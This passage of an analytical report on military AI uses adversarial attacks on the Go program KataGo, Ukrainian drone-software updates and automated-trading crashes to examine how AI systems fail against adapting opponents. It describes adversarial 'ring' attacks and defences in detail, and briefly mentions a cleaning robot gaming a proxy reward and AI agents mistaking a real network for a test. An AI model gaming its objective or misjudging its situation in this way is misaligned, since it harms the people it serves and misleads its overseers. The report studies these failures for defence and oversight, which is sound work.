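|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
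| KataGo May 2024, also trained on the newer attacks | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Most of the other attacks are variations on the ring. People hardly notice the differences and defend against them all in much the same way, but KataGo did not apply what it had learned from one ring to the next.

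Still, protecting KataGo against a fixed, known attack took few resources, and every defence increased the resources needed for new attacks. After nine rounds, a fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. But no defence held against an attacker that could adapt, a conclusion that Tseng and colleagues kept in the peer-reviewed version of April 2025.

The weakness may extend beyond Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-taught programs in small poker games and other settings against an opponent that could remove some of their possible actions. Well-chosen removals did much more harm than random ones, and further training did not repair the damage. Jamming and blocked routes also remove options in war, but these games had at most a few thousand states, so the comparison is only rough.

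An enemy will seldom be able to play millions of games against a weapon's software. KataGo's attackers had a copy to practise on, and nobody is known to have exploited the ring in the three years before they trained their adversarial program. The danger is greater if the enemy captures a working weapon, or if the weapon's developers have adapted a public model. Feldman and colleagues warn that an enemy can download and study such a model, and that adapting it changes only a small part of the network. Once someone has found a weakness, others may be able to exploit it without any software, as the Go expert did. In other respects, a Go program should be easier to defend than a weapon on a battlefield, since an attacker can only place a stone or pass and KataGo always sees the whole board.

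### Why a system can misjudge its own effects

KataGo's estimate of 99 per cent came from its training. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same experiments, KataGo's developer wrote that rings are so rare in self-play that the network gets too little data to learn them well. An opponent who steers the game towards rings is deliberately causing distribution shift.

Such an error can survive training because it is rare and adds little to the average penalty. A common penalty for a forecast is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If a network gives itself a 99 per cent chance of winning, the penalty is 0.01 when it wins and 4.6 when it loses. The average penalty is 0.056 if its 99 per cent forecasts are right 99 times in 100. If one position in 10,000 contains a ring and the network always gets it wrong, this adds about 0.0005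 to the average, less than a hundredth of the total, so training barely corrects the error. But the error becomes common if an enemy can produce a ring in every game.

A system may also predict its score correctly and still fail to do what its owners want, because the score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for their goals. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards. KataGo does not have this problem, since winning is exactly what its owners want. War has no such simple score. If a program earns points for destroying launchers and loses points for its own losses, its score leaves out the harm done when a power line falls and cuts off a hospital's supply. The program's confidence in a strike could still be perfectly accurate, because it refers only to the launcher.

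Sensors limit what the system can take into account. An aircraft's camera may show a vehicle but not the family in the building behind it. After the strike, the camera shows smoke and the radar loses track of the vehicle. Software that counts a lost track as a destroyed target will record a success even if the vehicle has driven away, and if developers retrain the system on those records, the next version will be trained on the error. The system may even misjudge what kind of situation it is in, like the AI agents that mistook a real computer network for a test.

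Other people's reactions are harder still to foresee. When KataGo searches ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. This makes sense against a copy of itself, but the adversary played differently, so the predictions were wrong. A military system trained against simulated enemies faces the same difficulty once real ones change their tactics. Feldman and colleagues describe war as two sides adapting to each other in ways that neither can predict with any certainty. Bystanders adapt as well. After a few strikes on a road, civilian drivers may switch to the tracks that military trucks had been using, and a classifier that relied on location would start to confuse civilian vehicles with military ones.

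Asking a system to explain itself may not reveal its hidden weaknesses. An explanation is usually a simplified account of a much larger calculation, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, a display might highlight a tank's hull as the reason for a classification when the classifier would have given the same answer from the shadow alone. The KataGo experiments do not test this point, because Go programs do not explain their moves in words. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, report that even for a fairly narrow task such as recognising objects, explainability often degrades when the data change. Explanations may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when a commander most needs them.

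### What warning methods can catch

Engineers have several ways to make a system signal when it may be wrong. The simplest is calibration, which adjusts the system's stated confidence to match its results, so that forecasts of 90 per cent come true about nine times in ten. This corrects general overconfidence, but it holds only on average across the cases that engineers have collected. A network could be perfectly calibrated on ordinary games and still be wrong almost every time it reports a 99 per cent chance of winning against the ring attack.

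An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately and run on the same input. If five models call an object a tank and five call it a tractor, a person should check. The method works when the models make different mistakes, as Go programs partly did. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, so comparing programs might have revealed a problem in many positions. However, human players later beat both programs with ring attacks, and the vision transformer proved vulnerable as well. All these programs had trained by similar forms of self-play. Feldman and colleagues recommend using a variety of models so that one weakness does not disable a whole force, and the Go results suggest that the models must also be trained in different ways.

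Novelty detection raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar compared with the training data. A large ring might well trigger it, but the gift attack probably would not because, as KataGo's developer explains, the same shape of stones occurs fairly often in real games and is nearly always harmless. The shape becomes dangerous only when the moves come in a certain order and the repetition rule applies. Novelty detection also cannot respond to anything the sensors miss, and it cannot determine whether an unusual situation calls for an unusual action; for example, an alarm triggered by any departure from human practice would have gone off at move 37.

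None of these methods would detect that a score leaves out the hospital. The system also needs a safe way to respond when a method flags a problem. An AI system advising a headquarters can report low confidence and let the staff take over. But if an air defence system holds fire whenever it encounters something unfamiliar, the enemy can stop it firing by presenting it with unfamiliar objects.

### Does a commander have to understand the system?

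Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue that defence organisations need to understand clearly how an AI system works to use it safely and in line with their strategy. Companies often keep their methods secret, so they propose letting trusted government partners inspect those methods under contract. They also want armed forces to build their own expertise, partly because some planning methods rest on the assumption that small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the result, which is often untrue in war. The assumption can also fail in Go, where a single stone can decide whether a group forms a ring.

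*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can use a system responsibly without seeing how it reaches its outputs. An operator can get to know it as they would a new colleague, or as a handler would an animal, by learning what it does well and how to tell when it is near its limits. Explanations may help an operator gain this familiarity but cannot replace it.

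Wood and Rebera argue that by default a commander should not deploy an opaque system, and should prefer a deterministic one or a human subordinate if either will do. They make an exception for a commander who faces too many threats to judge each one well. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, so she may give the system a narrow task, such as intercepting incoming missiles and drones, to save her attention for the rest. The less she knows about the system, the tighter the limits should be on where and for how long it operates. She should not use it without a basic understanding of the mistakes it might make.

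KataGo is a difficult case for both sides. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for years and knew it well by any ordinary standard, but its excellent public record included no opponent who was training to beat it. Its confidence also stayed high almost until the capture, unlike an animal that grows nervous before it fails. Familiarity also takes time, and Wood and Rebera acknowledge that developers may retrain a system within weeks, before anyone can fully review the last version. AI-guided drones in Ukraine are an example of this problem.

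KataGo's code and network are public, but access to its inner workings did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found parts of the network that responded differently to ring positions, and KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional design might be the cause because it judged groups of stones too locally. The explanation was sensible, but the vision transformer failed too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions.

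A plain description of the failure did help. A player can learn in minutes that the program misjudges large rings, and then watch for them, without knowing anything about the network. A commander could use the same kind of knowledge to decide where a weapon may operate. To get it, someone with access to a copy of the system and a budget for the work has to attack the system before the enemy does. This supports Lindelauf and Meerveld's position on inspection and in-house expertise, and Wood and Rebera's on what a commander needs to know.

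How far a test record can substitute for understanding a system depends mostly on how freely the enemy can choose the conditions. Trials may justify trusting a system that intercepts known types of rocket over the sea, because the attacker can do little to make a rocket unfamiliar. They justify less trust in a program that plans manoeuvres against a thinking opponent. Simpson argues that commanders have a duty to follow software known to achieve better results at lower risk to their own people and to civilians. But commanders do not yet know this about software tested only against opponents who were not trying to find its weaknesses.

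## AI-guided drones in Ukraine: weapons revised during a war

In Ukraine, both armies look for conditions in which the other side's drone software fails. Developers retrain the software in response. A few weeks later, a unit may be flying the same drone with a different AI model, so its commanders have to plan attacks with a weapon that keeps changing.

### What AI does on the drones

Most of the small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera, so the pilot needs a radio link until impact. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block the signal within 200 to 300 metres. The pilot then loses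 control just before the drone reaches its target.

Last-stretch guidance is meant to solve this problem. The pilot finds a target on the video, marks it and hands over control while the drone is still outside the jammed area. Software on the drone then tracks the marked object from frame to frame and steers towards it. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this that consists of a camera and a small computer board and costs about $50 to $100.

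Recognition software labels objects in the video as tanks, trucks or soldiers, which helps a tired pilot and is essential if no pilot is watching. CSIS puts its average range in combat at 1 km. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called machine vision on frontline drones "raw" and said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

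To navigate without satellite signals, a drone compares the ground below it with stored maps and satellite images. Ukraine's long-range drones use this method to follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints around Russian air defences. When CSIS wrote about the Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against oil refineries, the drone flew parts of its route by itself, but a person still did most of the steering on the final approach.

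Group coordination was the least developed of these uses in mid-2025. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian drones flying in test groups of two to six, with wings in different colours so they could recognise each other. A Ukrainian start-up had tested a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones and that the company says can strike 300 km away.

### Who chooses the target

With last-stretch guidance, the pilot chooses the target and the software only completes the attack. CSIS found in 2025 that people still decided whether to attack, and that there were no drones on the battlefield it would call autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War agreed that neither side was using AI drones at scale, but relayed a report that Russian drones operating in groups selected targets and struck them without an operator's approval.

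The evidence from 2026 is less clear about whether a person approves each attack, especially far behind the front. Ukraine uses the US-made Hornet drone against supply routes 50 to 150 km behind Russian lines. Analysts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) say that it finds and tracks targets by itself after launch towards a designated area. If nobody confirms the attack, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and people choose only the area and the kinds of target. *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* (Euromaidan Press) reports a narrower claim by Ukraine's defence ministry, that models trained on the ministry's data allow a drone to detect targets independently in a defined area. Such a drone might still need approval to attack them.

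One developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, says in Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* that drones operated completely autonomously in tests near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. This is a developer's account of his own field, and it does not show that such attacks are common. People were still flying most battlefield drones remotely in July 2026, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary even in the medium term. He warns that if a drone flies 200 km on its own, an error on the way could make it a threat to civilians or friendly troops.

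### How much the guidance helps

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and that a unit may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a unit needs an average of about eight drones for one hit at a success rate of 12 per cent, and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

The real gain could be smaller for several reasons. Skilled pilots already succeed in 30 to 50 per cent of missions, so they have less to gain than beginners. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that quadcopters with machine vision often fail to get within range of a target. If the 70–80 per cent figure covers only drones that locked on, it leaves out those losses. A hit also does not always destroy a tank, because the software steers towards the tank rather than its weakest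 part.

The ministry says that another system trained on its data analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects about 70 per cent of enemy targets. A commander would also need to know the false alarm rate, because a system that marked every vehicle as hostile would detect all the enemy's trucks but be useless on a road with civilian traffic.

Outside observers can find it hard to explain why a drone failed. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

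### From footage to update and back

The Ukrainian team now called Avengers began as volunteers in 2022, when Russian columns were driving along main roads in the north. The team labelled images from roadside cameras and trained models to recognise the vehicles. After the Russians retreated from the north, these models became much less useful, and the team had to start again with drone video, in which vehicles are smaller and appear from changing angles.

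Most footage now comes through Delta, the digital system Ukrainian forces use to share what they see. People label the vehicles in each image under common rules that also cover the season and the image resolution. Ukraine opened this data to its companies and allies in March 2026 (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). A drone maker can select footage shot with a similar camera from the height at which its drone flies, and use it to train a small model for that drone. Small models run on cheap chips and, in the team's experience, are more accurate at a narrow task than one large model.

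Avengers tests models on images that are not in the training data. For a tank, these include images of it in other colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net. A model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on them. But the test images can only include disguises that somebody has already thought of.

The developers then have to get the new version to the units. Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound, is updated remotely. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then trains the system on them and updates all the stations. Most drone makers have technicians who travel to the front to gather information and make upgrades in person, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

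Russia has adapted in response. By 1 June 2026, pictures had appeared of Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes or white swirls (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). The engineer Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", the same problem that a large ring of stones caused for KataGo. Russia had already put tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023, and a US military technologist later confirmed that this could confuse image-matching software.

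Humphreys thinks any one paint pattern will work only briefly. Developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the pattern. Paint is cheaper than labelling thousands of images, which seems to favour the Russians. However, Newdick points out that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a striped truck. The paint may not affect infrared cameras at all. When Newdick wrote, it was still unknown how well the paint worked.

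People can easily see through the disguise, and the paint makes a truck more conspicuous to them. The paint is therefore most useful where jamming or distance already prevents a pilot from guiding the drone. Paint and jamming each make the other more effective, so testing the software against each separately could overstate how well it would perform against both.

Estimates for the whole cycle are rough. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* puts the front-line innovation cycle at months, or sometimes weeks, and the Irregular Warfare Center says technologies have a shelf life measured in weeks. Both estimates refer to military technology in general, not recognition models alone. Zvook's figure of one week covers only data collection.

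Frequent updates also limit what the enemy can learn from a captured drone. Russian forces have captured a Hornet and taken it apart, but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press's *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. If they do obtain a working copy, Ukraine may have replaced that version before they find a weakness in it.

### Why most models do not learn in flight

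These accounts mostly describe models that stay fixed until people retrain and replace them. The Institute for the Study of War says that drones with machine learning cannot adapt to battlefield conditions without human fine-tuning. CSIS writes more broadly of systems that learn from each operation, but in its cases engineers collect data, retrain a model and send out an update.

There are practical reasons for this. An attack drone that hits its target destroys itself and anything it might have learned. Training also takes more computing power and memory than running a finished model, and a $50 module has little of either. Above all, the drone seldom gets data showing whether it chose the right target. Its camera cannot show whether a truck is an inflatable decoy, and the recording ends when the drone explodes.

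Reusable drones and gun turrets could learn more easily. A turret that learned on board could adjust to a new enemy drone after the first attack instead of waiting a week for an update, even while jamming cut it off from headquarters. But onboard learning would remove several of the features that make the present system manageable.

Copies of the same learning weapon would come to behave differently. Suppose two identical turrets guard different roads. One detects hundreds of birds and becomes slower to fire at small objects, while the other detects mostly enemy drones and becomes quicker. If a commander moved the second turret to the first road, it might shoot at birds or at a friendly drone. Variety can protect a force against a shared weakness, but planners would not have chosen these differences and might not know about them.

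The enemy could also feed the weapon misleading experience. If a turret learns to ignore objects that fly past without attacking, the enemy can send harmless drones past it every day for a week and then send armed drones of the same shape. The enemy could try something similar against central retraining by staging scenes for Ukrainian cameras, but the people who label the footage might notice, and the retrained model still has to pass tests.

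Training a neural network on new data can erase old skills, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same numbers to recognise many different things, so if it trains only on trucks in snow, the changes that help it in winter may damage its ability to recognise trucks under summer leaves, and nobody would notice until spring. Developers reduce the problem by mixing old images into each new round of training, which is easy with a central archive of millions of frames but difficult on a small chip.

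Finally, a drone that kept learning in use would have changed since its last test, so nobody would have tested the version in use. A force could limit the learning to a few settings, such as how the camera adapts to poor light, keep those settings within fixed bounds, and test the extremes in advance. This becomes harder as the learning becomes more useful.

### A better model with three days of tests

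Retraining by people avoids most of these problems, but planners still have to decide when to deploy the retrained model. Suppose a unit sends 100 drones a day against supply trucks. Its current model used to hit a real truck on 60 of those flights, but now hits one on only 40 because the enemy has set out inflatable trucks. Developers retrain the model on pictures of the decoys. In 60 trial flights over three days, the new version hits real trucks 55% of the time. Thorough tests would take another ten days.

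Each day of waiting means 15 fewer hits, so a ten-day wait means 150 fewer. Trucks that get through carry ammunition, so the delay also gets soldiers on the unit's own side killed. The update helps only until the enemy replaces the decoys. If that happens after 30 days, the update adds at most 450 hits, of which a ten-day wait would lose a third and a month of tests would lose all.

Suppose that the new version has a fault. Inflatable trucks are cold, so the model has learned to treat warmth as the sign of a real truck. It is now more likely to accept any warm, truck-sized object as a target, and on one flight in 200 it attacks a civilian bus. Even with buses on the road, the 60 trial flights would miss this fault about 74 per cent of the time (0.995^60). Trials on a range without buses would always miss it. The improvement against decoys is easier to detect in a short trial because it affects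 15 flights in 100, compared with one in 200 for the fault.

The planner can use the new version on some flights while the tests continue. The table assumes that the old version never attacks buses and that decoys are equally common on all roads.

| Use of the new version for ten days | Extra trucks hit | Buses hit if the fault exists |
|---|---|---|
| No flights | 0 | 0 |
| All flights | 150 | 5 |
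| One flight in ten, on all roads | 15 | 0.5 |
| Only on roads without civilian traffic, half of all flights | 75 | 0 |

If the planner puts the chance of such a fault at one in ten and uses the new version everywhere, the drones would attack half a bus on average. That average is misleading because every drone runs the same software, so the drones would most likely attack no buses but have a one-in-ten chance of attacking about five. The unit may also be slow to discover the fault if jamming cuts the video before impact.

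Restricting the new version to roads without civilian traffic is the best of these options, because it gains half the benefit and avoids this fault completely. But it protects only against faults that planners have thought of. If the model had instead become worse at telling friendly trucks from enemy ones, a military road near the front would be one of the worst places to try it.

### Controlling the updates

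A force can manage this choice much better if it knows which version each drone carries. Version control means giving every model a number and recording what data trained it, which tests it passed, what it does worse than the previous version and which units have it. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that developers keep a record of each autonomous function, with its known risks, its tests and what operators must learn about it. The record would be revised when the intended use changes. For drones in Ukraine, a new version would also have to require a revision, because the record would otherwise soon describe software that nobody uses.

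Upgrades at the front make such records harder to keep. A technician who fixes a problem for one brigade may leave it with a software version that headquarters doesn't know about. If one of the brigade's drones then hits the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know what software it carried and what the operator did. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) recommends a continuous archive of system functions, decisions and operator inputs. An attack drone would have to transmit its part of the record before impact, which jamming often prevents, so the force should at least log each drone's software version before launch.

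Fixed tests are the best protection against forgetting. Every update has to pass the same set, including targets that the enemy has not used for months and objects that a drone must never attack, such as buses and friendly vehicles. In the example, testing on a few hundred thermal images of buses would probably have revealed the fault in an afternoon, without any flights. Avengers' separate test images are a start. Developers should not be able to train on the test images, and testers should add new cases without dropping old ones, because an enemy can bring back an old decoy.

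Testing an update with a few units first limits the damage from faults that the fixed tests miss. The one-in-ten option in the table provides 100 flights in ten days, which gives about a 39 per cent chance that the bus fault appears at least once. The trial therefore can't certify the new version, and it helps mainly by reducing the number of drones that carry the fault. The trial units should also face varied conditions. If the most skilled brigade gets every update first, its pilots may correct errors that others would not notice.

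Units can return to an earlier version only if they still have it and can reinstall it without a good connection. Someone must also have the authority to order the return on suspicion, before an investigation is complete. Commanders will be reluctant to do so because the earlier version attacks decoys. A rule agreed in advance helps, for example that every unit returns to the earlier version after two unexplained attacks on the wrong kind of vehicle. Drones already out of contact will still complete their attacks with the faulty newer version.

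Commanders can allow only the older version in some areas, such as roads with heavy civilian traffic or places where friendly troops are advancing. Units must then keep both versions and load the right one, and under pressure they will sometimes load the wrong one. Software that prevents the drone from arming outside the area approved for its version would prevent many of these mistakes, provided the drone can determine its location despite the jamming.

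Operators also have to keep up with software updates. CSIS reports that they can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, so a short course with each major update is practical. But an update can also make their experience misleading. A pilot who knows that the old version confuses wrecks with tanks may keep watching for wrecks and not notice when the new version confuses buses with tanks.

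In CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026), Kateryna Bondar said that Ukraine is changing its tactics and doctrine almost in real time. Doctrine that changes this fast can still specify who may approve a software update, which tests come first, where the new version may fly and who can withdraw it, even though any description of what the drone does will soon be out of date. Those rules can stay the same while the software changes, and crews who have never met can rely on them.

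## The 2010 stock market crash: automated systems reacting to each other

Careful control of updates helps a force know its own software, but it helps much less once that software and an opponent's react to each other within seconds. The best record of such an interaction comes from the US stock market. On 6 May 2010, share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Regulators did not attribute this "flash crash" to a malfunction.

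### What happened on 6 May 2010

The main account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 2010 blog post, *Flash Crash report released*, reprints its summary.

Traders were already nervous that day about European government debt. Orders to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Two minutes later a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company had combined manual trading with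 programs that considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very fast, probably bought the first batches. They avoid holding many contracts, so by 2:41 they were selling too. Their trades raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. The fast traders' computers then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, while the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

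The fund's program in effect used trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb. This often works, but it fails when much of the volume comes from computers selling to each other.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard operates when waiting orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading then restarts with an auction, as it does each morning. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51. Five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, but the pause seems to have helped because it interrupted the loop while new buyers placed orders.

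Individual shares went through a second crisis, which pauses made worse. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop after a sharp price movement so that people could check the data. As firms stopped or withdrew separately, some shares had almost no buyers left. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. By about 3:00 people had checked their systems and returned, and most prices were back to normal. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled those trades.

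Kirilenko and his colleagues compared the fast traders' behaviour during the crash with their behaviour on the three previous days, second by second, and found that the relation between these firms' trades and price movements had not changed. Behaviour that had done no obvious harm on ordinary days became part of a crash because conditions were different. This does not prove that the fast traders caused the crash. They and the other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the fund's 75,000. The fund's role is also disputed. The data company Nanex argues that the fund never placed orders that would execute at once, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its sell orders were of that kind.

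### Knight Capital: a fault inside one firm

An automated trading system can also go wrong very quickly without interacting with other systems. On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital made 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed trades and stopped the routine, without retesting the routine afterwards. When 212 customer orders triggered the routine, the server kept sending orders long after those customer orders had been filled.

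Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error. The e-mails were not designed as alerts (SEC, 2013), and nobody acted on them.

Knight could have found this fault without knowing anything about other traders. A second technician could have compared the eight servers, and a simple check could have compared the system's outgoing orders with its incoming ones. An army that has lost track of which drones carry which software has the same kind of problem, and version control can solve it. Version control would not have prevented the flash crash, because knowing exactly which program it was running would not have let the fund predict how other firms' programs would react.

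### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million textbook

Two booksellers on Amazon produced a much simpler loop in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague looked for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, and found two new copies at well over a million dollars each. Eisen checked the prices every day and found that a seller called profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook, slightly undercutting it. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order.

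Each round therefore multiplied the price by 1.270589 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. If bordeebook's price starts at $100, it is 100 × 1.268^n dollars after n rounds and reaches $23.7 million after about 52 rounds, less than eight weeks at one round a day. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program lowered its price to $134.97.

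Suppose bordeebook's programmer had tested the program alone. Rival prices of $10, $50 and $100 would have produced sensible prices of $12.71, $63.53 and $127.06. A test on a year of other sellers' real prices would also have found nothing wrong, because recorded prices do not react to hers. The fault lies in the product of the two sellers' pricing factors, and she would have known only her own.

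She could test the program against a copy of itself, but the result would depend on how closely the copy resembles the real rival. The table shows the price after 52 rounds, starting from $100, for several pairs of factors.

| First seller's factor | Second seller's factor | Change per round | Price after 52 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.270589 (bordeebook) | 0.9983 (profnath) | +26.8% | $23 million |
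| 1.270589 (bordeebook) | 1.270589 (a copy) | +61.4% | $6.6 trillion |
| 0.9983 (profnath) | 0.9983 (a copy) | −0.34% | $84 |
| 1.001 | 0.9983 (profnath) | −0.07% | $96 |
| 1.002 | 0.9983 (profnath) | +0.03% | $102 |

If each seller had tested its pricing software against a copy of itself, bordeebook would have seen prices spiral upward, while profnath would have seen them fall slowly, the opposite of what happened. In the last two rows, a tiny update by one seller turns a falling price into a rising one. Armies that retrain their software every few weeks could likewise turn a stable interaction into an unstable one without either side noticing.

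Eisen points out that neither program had a "built-in sanity check" on its prices. Either seller could have stopped the spiral by setting a maximum price of, say, $500, without knowing the other's factor or even that the other used a program.

### The argument for a "flash war"

The defence analyst Paul Scharre gave the title "Flash War" to a part of *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons. In a flash war, opposing weapons would react to each other and turn a minor incident into serious fighting before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs drove down share prices in 2010. The danger would be greatest where the two forces are close together.

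Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect competition to push states towards a similar situation with autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait for signals to travel and an operator to respond, so an autonomous one has an advantage. They quote Robert Work, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events outpaced human reactions, as in electronic warfare, but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. Altmann and Sauer also draw on a Cold War test, under which a weapon makes crises more dangerous if it gives either side more reason to attack quickly, before gathering reliable information. Autonomous weapons facing each other at short range seem to fail this test, since the side that fires first may destroy the other's weapons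 before they can respond.

Suppose two rival navies each have a group of armed, uncrewed boats in a disputed strait, 2 km apart. Side A's boats switch on their targeting radar whenever another vessel turns towards them. Side B's boats treat targeting radar as preparation for an attack and launch small drones as a precaution. Side A's boats treat any launch as an attack and open fire. Then a rudder jams on one of B's boats, turning it towards A and setting off this sequence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 2 km in about seven seconds. Each rule is defensible, and both navies may have tested their own boats thoroughly, but the fighting starts before any officer has looked at a screen.

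A navy could run its software against thousands of simulated opponents, and would probably find crude loops like the one with the radar and the drones. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it says that nobody could ever train for, test or truly foresee what follows when two adversaries' systems interact at speed. But the navy cannot get the enemy's current software, so it can't rule out other loops.

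### How far a battle resembles a market

All traders in the E-Mini use one exchange, which can stop them all at once. The authorities can also change the rules for everyone. After the crash, the SEC and the major exchanges agreed on a trial rule that would pause trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes, as Gordon (2010) reported in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*. No one has these powers over two opposing forces, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. A navy that pauses on its own is more like the firms that withdrew separately on 6 May, except that the enemy may keep firing at it.

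In other respects, a loop of automated reactions is easier to contain in war than in a market. The fast traders' computers could sell the same contracts to each other thousands of times, but a boat can fire each missile only once. If each side in the strait has ten boats with four missiles each, the fight ends after at most 80 shots unless somebody sends more. Distance also slows the loop. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second takes 20 minutes to travel 300 km, so the loop can run in seconds only at close range. And a clash between boats becomes a war only if political leaders commit other forces.

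Leaders have often chosen not to retaliate after deadly accidents. Britain did not treat the loss of its Tornado in 2003 as an attack, but the country that shot the aircraft down was an ally. A rival government would have more reason to suspect that a supposed accident was deliberate, and its commanders might urge it to act before it lost more ships.

These objections make it unlikely that machines could start and fight a whole war by themselves, but they are less convincing against the smaller claim that machines could start a battle which leaders then fail to contain. Part of the protection against a clash spreading also depends on how forces are organised. On 6 May the fall spread from futures to shares because some traders bought cheap futures and sold shares at the same time. A local clash could spread in a similar way if an alarm from one group of boats automatically loosened the firing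 rules of missile batteries along the coast.

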